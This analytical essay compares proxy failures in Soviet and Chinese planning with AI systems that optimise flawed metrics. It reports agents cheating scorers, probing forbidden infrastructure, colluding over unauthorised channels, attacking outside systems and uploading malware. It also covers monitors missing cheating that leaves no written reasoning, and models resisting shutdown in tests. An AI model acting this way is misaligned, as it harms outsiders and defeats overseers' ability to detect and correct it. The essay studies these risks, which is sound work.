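In one training task described in OpenAI's report, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway and was rewarded for copying it, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the main model in the incident, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of these runs, probing of off-limits infrastructure also increased. Messages between agents through unauthorized channels did not become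 much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

Training had therefore selected for agents that exploit scorers, and those agents then took a test with a scorer. The case supports Demski and Garrabrant's idea that optimization itself can produce an adversary, but it does not show how much optimization that takes.

The impossible tasks add something like extremal Goodhart. A flag is decent evidence of skill when the task has a legitimate solution, but it can only be evidence of cheating when the task has none. This change of regime was already present in the test, whose creators have said that some of the tasks may be impossible, so optimization did not cause it.

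Neither label explains why Hugging Face suffered. The score did not count harm to outsiders, which makes that harm an omitted feature of the kind Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Neth model. Such harm can also occur when nobody is trying to fool a scorer. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises and had not tried to evade oversight. It attributes the harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

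The known mechanisms therefore seem enough to explain these incidents. The incidents became serious because the agents also had reach that neither company had intended to give them.

### Whether newer models cheat more

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the clearest independent comparison, described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It used an automated monitor to look for attempts to break the rules in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

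| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods play a large part. The differences among the three OpenAI models are too small to interpret. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

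These results seem to conflict with METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested. But AISI and METR used different tasks, instructions and definitions of cheating, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. In tests that OpenAI created after the July incident, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. By comparison, the highest and lowest rates in AISI's table differ by less than a factor of two. Cheating rates therefore depend on the setting as well as the model, and figures from different testers cannot be combined into a reliable trend.

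Comparisons within a single training run avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the first copy used the style that the grader rewarded in its documents 70 percent of the time, and the second copy used that same style 30 percent of the time, the model would favor the grader's preference by 40 percentage points.

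This gap tended to grow from early to late versions. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so later versions' better absorption of documents does not fully explain the result. A late version's honesty also depended much more than an early version's did on whether the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that training on rewards can make a model more attentive to its grader, at least when developers do nothing to prevent it. However, siding with a grader is not the same as cheating, and the evidence comes from one training run of a model that is no longer current.

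Højmark and colleagues summarize related findings from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward.

Other evidence points towards improvement. Anthropic recreated a cybersecurity exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning also became less common across Anthropic's released models, and more alignment training reduced it on a test that the training had not used. The drop from 80 to 30 percent is harder to interpret,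 because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

The evidence does not show that cheating simply rises with capability. Training that accidentally rewards cheating seems to make it more common, while training against it seems to make it less common, and both can happen in the same model. As AISI points out, the rate of cheating is also a poor measure of harm, because more capable models may find more damaging methods. If attempts fell from 14 to 8 percent of runs but each did three times as much damage, total damage would rise by about 70 percent.

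### Automated repair of alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce all ten alignment failures it was asked to address. According to Anthropic's longer write-up, the study covered common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude proposed changes to a model's training, tested the results and tried again. The fixes improved the models' scores on the safety tests without making them less capable.

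On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. For example, if the model had originally behaved honestly in 60 percent of test cases, the automated researchers would have raised that to 94 percent and the human researchers to 68 percent.

This is a counterexample to the idea that stronger optimization always makes a flawed proxy fail. The safety tests were proxies, and Claude searched for methods that would raise the scores. The best methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld and in an automated audit that simulated hostile conversations, which suggests that they did more than exploit quirks of the original tests. They remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked on.

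The result is less reassuring about the incidents, because a fix that makes a model more honest in conversation may not affect an agent that works for days on an impossible task. A 4.7-fold increase in model size is also modest. Anthropic wrote in September that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance, and that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident.

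A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because training might have taught them to evade detection.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to cheat, of which monitors can detect 80. Further training removes 90 percent of the detectable attempts but only 20 percent of the others, which leaves 8 detectable attempts and 16 hidden ones. The measured rate has fallen by 90 percent and the true rate by 76 percent, and monitors now miss two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

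Monitors already miss some of this behavior. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87 percent of the cheating that AISI detected. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40 percent of cases. Anthropic found that its new monitor of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

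### Why these cases do not isolate optimization strength

A new model usually differs from the last one in ability, training tasks, safety training, instructions and monitoring, and any of these could change how often it cheats. Size alone probably does not explain the July incident, because OpenAI describes the internal model that drove most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the internal model had also trained while the earlier message board was in use, so its experience was different. Its 95 percent share of the agents does not show that it was more prone to misbehave, since neither report says how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

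Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that make the products being studied. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the incident investigation and to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of that report's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Like famous planning disasters, these incidents are probably unrepresentative. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew of, which involved seven runs in all. This gives some idea of how rare such incidents are, although most of the transcripts probably came from runs that had no opportunity to harm outsiders, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

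The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from ExploitGym, where OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do. Agents that could reason more were more likely to join the message board. The tasks and scoring rule were the same, so stronger search could be the cause. But an agent that works longer also has more time to come across the board, even if it doesn't search any better. OpenAI's figures cover how often agents joined, not how many tasks they solved honestly, so they cannot show at what point extra reasoning stopped serving the real goal.

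## What stopped planning failures, and whether it would stop an AI system's

Even the worst planning failures stopped short of total ruin. The Riazan fraud came out in less than two years, China's famine eased after the government cut its grain quotas, and Soviet whalers left some whales alive. Sceptics who treat these outcomes as the worst that proxy failure can do assume that whatever stopped the planners would also stop an AI system. Some of the checks on planners have plausible substitutes in AI systems, but others worked only because a plan needed people to carry it out.

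### Local knowledge that plans left out

Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* that formal plans work only because people do many things that aren't in the plans. One of his examples is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow their official instructions exactly and production slows sharply. He calls the knowledge people need beyond the formal plan *metis*, a Greek word for the practical skill people get from long experience with similar but seldom identical tasks. Its counterpart is *techne*, knowledge that people can write down as precise rules.

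Soviet planning depended on metis at every level. Gosplan's specialists knew which bridges could not take a cement truck. Factories used unofficial supply agents, called *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who traded favours and surplus goods for parts the official system had failed to deliver. Families on collective farms grew food on small private plots, which yielded far more per hectare than the collective fields. These practices reduced the harm from bad targets, since a factory with the wrong steel might swap it, and a family whose collective farm did badly still had its own potatoes. They also helped keep bad targets in place, because planners saw factories fulfil plans that would have failed if everyone had followed them literally.

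Planners could also destroy this brake. In 1958 Chinese communes took over most private plots and replaced home cooking with communal canteens, which left families with little to fall back on when harvests failed.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, asks whether machine learning could capture some of this tacit knowledge, but leaves the question open. In his view, a large language model is neither techne nor metis. It is a simplified representation of a mass of text, but it does not work by rules that anyone could write down. Such a model has processed a lot of informal advice that ministries did not record in their tables. It may contain general knowledge, such as that old bridges often can't carry heavy trucks, but not whether a particular bridge can.

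Local knowledge limits proxy failure only if people use it to serve the goal. The officials who arranged Riazan's circular meat sales knew their shops and farms very well, and they used that knowledge to raise the proxy.

### Officials with aims of their own

Most of the people who carried out plans did not want their neighbours to starve or their region to lose its cattle. In Riazan, Larionov's deputy and a senior statistician both tried to intervene, but Larionov overrode them. Officials may have done more good by quietly asking less of a village than the plan required, but such leniency leaves few records, so nobody can say how much harm it prevented. Officials also wanted promotion, and in China that apparently led some provincial leaders to take more grain.

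An AI system might instead learn human judgement from examples. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that it could learn this well. She is answering the claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future built on a list of values with one item missing, such as a dislike of boredom, could be nearly worthless. Someone listing human values from memory might forget an item, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Grace suggests that if AI systems learn values as well as they have learned faces, their errors may be no larger than the differences between people's values. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share human values until it is free to act on its own.

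Grace's comparison concerns systems that produce typical examples, whereas proxy failure comes from searching for the highest score. Suppose a program that rates how much a picture looks like a face is right about nearly every photograph. A search through all possible pictures for the highest rating could still return a pattern that no person would recognize as a face. Her evidence is therefore good support for an AI system that imitates what a decent official would do, but weaker support for one that searches hard for whatever a learned model of decency rates highest.

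Grace also doubts that companies will want all-out maximizers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If all-out maximizers cause expensive surprises, buyers have a reason to choose something milder. Grace acknowledges that this reason is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

Officials also differ from one another, which makes a harmful scheme harder to carry out. If a fraud needs ten officials and each independently has an even chance of refusing, all ten will agree about once in a thousand attempts. Ten copies of one AI model that always made the same choice would all agree half the time. Real copies vary more than that, since hundreds of the ExploitGym agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face. But a developer who wanted some agents to refuse would have to create the variety that a ministry gets automatically.

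### The need for cooperation

People with no official power also slowed plans down. When Soviet officials forced peasants onto collective farms in the winter of 1929–30, many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, which worsened the country's food supply. In March 1930 Stalin publicly blamed local officials for going too far, and within months the share of peasant households on collective farms fell from over half to about a quarter. The government then resumed the drive, and famine followed in 1932–33.

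*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general argument on this need for cooperation. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without human work and thought, so those in charge have a reason to keep people fed and reasonably content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, people could lose their wages and bargaining power. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

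Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies committed atrocities even while they depended on people, but argue that people still had some influence in those societies and that the societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

The Great Leap Forward shows how late this check can act. The Chinese state depended on peasants to grow its grain, yet it took so much that millions of them starved. That dependence may help explain why the government eventually retreated, since starving farmers grow less. An AI system that needed nobody's labour would not face even this late check. But today's AI systems still rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so the argument is about a possible future economy.

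### How false reports helped and harmed

Lying about output could limit the damage from a target, because a manager who invents a ton of meat doesn't have to slaughter anything. Of the 150,000 tons that Riazan reported in 1959, at least 48,000 were cattle that stayed on the farms or meat from circular sales. If officials had supplied that amount by slaughtering more of the region's own animals, genuine deliveries would have been 80 percent higher than the actual 60,000 tons, and the herd would have shrunk even faster. But the false reports also hid the state of the herd from Moscow, which kept praising the region while its officials stripped the farms.

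Whether a false report helps or harms people depends largely on what the state does with it. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30 percent of whatever the village reports. If the village reports 80 tonnes, it hands over 24 and keeps 76. If its leaders report 150, it hands over 45 and keeps 55. Soviet managers who hid capacity made the first kind of false report, and officials who inflated harvests in 1958 made the second.

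AI systems can also fake a measurement, and sometimes that is the less harmful way to score well. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its program passes wastes the user's money but changes nothing outside the computer. Faking can become much more harmful when agents expect someone to check. The ExploitGym agents, for example, attacked another company mostly to make their cheating look legitimate.

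A weaker AI system could inspect a stronger one's work. In a discussion under his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that might corrupt the cameras people use to judge its work. He expects most ways of doing this to pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker system could detect those hints, and the stronger one would then get a low reward. He thinks this protection would eventually break down, but quite late. Like the inspections that found fraud on Riazan's state farms in the spring of 1959, it works only if someone acts on the findings.

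### Slow execution

Central plans took years to prepare and their factories took years to build, so planners often had time to discover a mistake before it had done most of its damage. But slowness helps only if the harm appears before the plan is finished, which did not happen in the German spruce forests.

AI agents can leave people much less time to respond. The ExploitGym agents attacked Hugging Face within days of setting up their message board. Automated monitoring could recover some of that time, because software can check actions about as fast as an agent takes them. But OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the attack and saw no need to stop the run. Faster detection would not have helped unless the staff had also judged the alert differently.

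### Christiano's scenario

Christiano's essay, *What failure looks like*, describes a future in which people keep trying to correct their proxies but gradually lose the ability to do so. Someone can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work, but can't learn to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her in the same way, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two tasks, since it can try enormous numbers of strategies for anything that people can measure.

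He applies this to several institutions. Police forces, for example, would use AI systems to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The systems would at first do this mostly by reducing crime, but later they would do it by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

For a while, people would notice such problems and fix them by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning, and they would have to find corrections by trial and error too. Trial and error would also need a measurable target, so it would have the same flaw. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong.

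The second half of the essay describes a more abrupt failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while good behaviour brings them more influence. Christiano warns that if people successfully handle small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings before a catastrophe.

Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people in the first scenario would not simply stop. He gives five reasons:

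- Each company or government that held back would lose ground to its rivals.
- People who profited from the systems would lobby against restrictions.
- The systems would raise every available statistic, so critics would have little to point to except a feeling that life was getting worse.
- People would depend on the systems and would lose the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves might resist, because losing control would lower their scores.

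Clarke supports these reasons with historical cases. In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe was better off trading, because its armed neighbours could otherwise devastate it in the Musket Wars, but together the sales gave settlers a foothold from which they took over much of the country. This is a good example of people losing control through choices that each made sense at the time, but not of proxy failure, because the settlers wanted the land itself.

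Clarke's more relevant example is CompStat, a police management system that tracks crime figures. He reports that recorded crime in New York fell by 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. He thinks the system may have done more harm than good, though a real fall of 40 percent would be a large benefit if the system had caused much of it. People eventually exposed the false figures, partly because they could see how the police department worked. Clarke fears that AI systems would be harder to inspect.

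In the comments on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that machine-learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains. He argues that replacing individual staff with AI systems should therefore not make fraud much harder to detect, although replacing a whole institution with one system might. Another commenter points out that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. An investigator can question the editor and consult other editors. The second comparison seems better for now, because investigators usually rely on witnesses and documents rather than on inspecting brains.

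In the discussion under his essay, Christiano writes that he expects people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he does not present his scenario as the most likely future. Carl Shulman, replying there, doubts that the slow decline in the first half of the essay would last long. He argues that people with fairly well-behaved AI systems would quickly use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expects that they would soon lose nearly all control.

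### The argument from earlier technology

Grue_Slinky, a user of the forum LessWrong, answered Christiano at the end of 2019 in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*. The post compares machine learning with linear programming and the first computers, which suddenly made a wide class of problems solvable. People applied the new methods widely, noticed where the answers were bad, and stopped using them there, though someone in 1950 might have worried that society would forget about love, honour and justice because no computer could calculate them. The post's main example is Dantzig, who gave up on his computer's absurd menus.

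Grue_Slinky also objected that there was no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. The third objection was that Christiano had not explained why ease of measurement should matter more than the other things that determine where machine learning does well, such as whether a large set of examples exists.

Two commenters make strong points. One thinks the scenario applies only when AI systems are responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent, and no earlier technology came close to that. Another points out that linear programming only gave advice. People could ignore its recommendations, so they could explore what the method could do with almost no risk. A system that learns by acting, or that takes actions for its users, can do harm before anyone reads its plan.

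The second point explains why people handled Dantzig's vinegar so easily. He saw the answer before anyone acted on it, and anyone could tell that it was wrong. The error in the cement plan, which would have sent trucks over weak bridges, was less obvious, and it took a specialist to catch it. If a system had dispatched the trucks itself, the specialist would have heard about the bridges afterwards. The precedent is therefore reassuring about AI systems that make suggestions to competent people, but much less so about agents like those in ExploitGym.

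Some commenters also offer social media as evidence that the problem had already begun. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that algorithms designed to get more clicks make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One commenter adds that the AI researcher Yann LeCun says Facebook had stopped working this way some time earlier. Neither the commenters nor Clarke, who repeats Russell's claim, gives measurements of the effect, so this is weak evidence.

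The second objection has weakened somewhat since 2019. Frontier models cheat on tests, which is direct evidence that AI systems can optimize for what developers measure at the expense of what developers want. Cheating on tests is still far from a society losing control of its institutions, and there is little evidence for that larger claim.

Farrell suggests another precedent, comparing the planners of the 1960s with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms would make society more efficient and harmonious. He sees Soviet-style planning and social media evangelism as two versions of high modernism, and calls the result of the latter "social media Brezhnevism". If he is right, noticing a new technology's bad results was not enough to make people drop it. Social media companies had a strong commercial reason to continue, and the critics who noticed the harm mostly lacked the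 power to stop them.

Farrell's comparison is about a shared way of thinking, however, and does not show that social media caused damage on the scale of Soviet planning. Scott thought the worst disasters required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. Farrell agrees with him that democracy is an important check and that it gives governments another source of information. Social media users could complain, vote for regulation or leave, while Chinese peasants in 1959 could not safely do any of these.

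### Institutions and AI systems of equal power

Sceptics could also point out that powerful institutions with imperfect goals already exist and have not destroyed the world. Grace makes this argument about corporations, which pursue goals such as profit and are far more capable than any individual. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would want. If those facts were enough to imply catastrophe, she argues, corporations should have caused one. Someone might answer that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the case for AI risk must then rest explicitly on those differences.

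This is a fair demand, and the restraints on planners help to meet it. Staff who refuse or leak, customers who leave, and courts that can punish directors do much to restrain a corporation. An AI system that did the same work without staff would escape the restraint that staff provide. Customers and courts could still restrain the company that owned it if they could see what the system was doing.

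A commenter on Raymond Douglas's post *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* says the US Federal Reserve should be compared with an AI system that has all its abilities and powers, not with a current chatbot, which is much easier to oversee. The Federal Reserve aims for high employment and stable prices, and it mostly pursues them within legal and ethical limits. The commenter argues that if someone built an AI system that could replace it and behaved equally well, people would say the problem of controlling AI had been solved.

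The commenter later withdrew the comparison as a criticism of Douglas, who had claimed only that control over institutions is imperfect. It is also an untested prediction, since no AI system with such powers exists. But it does reveal a mistake in one use of the historical record. Planning ministries did only limited damage partly because people staffed them, so their record is weak evidence about an equally powerful system without staff.

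The commenter still allows that institutions might be harder to control than AI systems. Developers can test copies of an AI system and adjust it gradually through training before they give it any power, which nobody can do with an institution. Planners lacked this safeguard, since they could not simulate the Great Leap Forward repeatedly before starting it. Testing is less reliable, though, if the AI system can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

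### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which people choose the best proxy they can and optimize it for as long as things seem to be improving. When things start to get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. This policy requires neither a perfect proxy nor an exact measure of the goal. It won't necessarily lead to the best outcome, and the first proxy may do harm immediately, but it should prevent a long decline.

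How well the policy works depends on how quickly people notice the decline, compared with how fast the optimizer moves. In Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), an optimizer that starts from 3 of each can raise x to about 3.6 before the total begins to fall from its peak of about 6.6. Suppose it raises x by 0.1 a month, and people learn of the decline six months after it begins. By the time they stop the optimizer, x is about 4.2 and the total has fallen to about 5, below the initial 6. If it raises x by 0.2 a month with the same delay, x reaches its maximum less than four months after the peak, and the total falls to about 4.25 before the first report of a decline arrives.

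Delay is a problem outside such examples. Leaded petrol made engines run better for decades before governments acted on its effects on health. Clarke thinks speed could help, because people are more likely to respond to a sudden problem than to a gradual one such as climate change, but they also have less time to fix a sudden problem. He leans towards thinking faster change is worse overall, since institutions move slowly even when the people in them are alarmed.

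People also need to know why things are getting worse. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile group could be causing the decline even though the optimizer is doing some good. Leaders can use the same uncertainty as an excuse, as China's did when they blamed much of the famine on the weather.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious policy of changing the proxy before the decline begins. They calculate how much true utility changes when each feature gets slightly more resources. They prove that if the proxy always covers the features where this change is largest and smallest, and nothing else changes, the optimizer will reach the best possible state, because it moves resources from where they do least good to where they do most. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature as well as true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't.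 The proof also relies on Compactness, which he rejects.

Stopping is more realistic, but Soviet whaling suggests that a visible decline with a known cause may not be enough to make officials stop. The fleets' own scientists had warned of the collapse, and officials in Moscow could have stopped the fleets with a telegram. They did not want to, because they were judged on meeting the plan rather than on preserving the whales. The policy therefore also needs someone who has the power to stop and would not lose too much by using it.

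AI developers have sometimes met this condition. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents broke into outside systems. A company can therefore stop its own systems during training, even at some commercial cost. Stopping is harder in the case Christiano and Clarke describe, where hospitals, police and businesses already depend on the systems and competitors are ready to take the customers of any company that stops.

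An AI system must also let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown in tests, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to allow shutdown is probably easier than designing a perfect proxy for every situation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano describes how people could lose the ability to switch AI systems off without any single act of resistance. If people hand enough of the world's work to a collective system much more powerful than they are, they eventually can't reverse the change, because AI systems that don't want it reversed would be doing almost everything.
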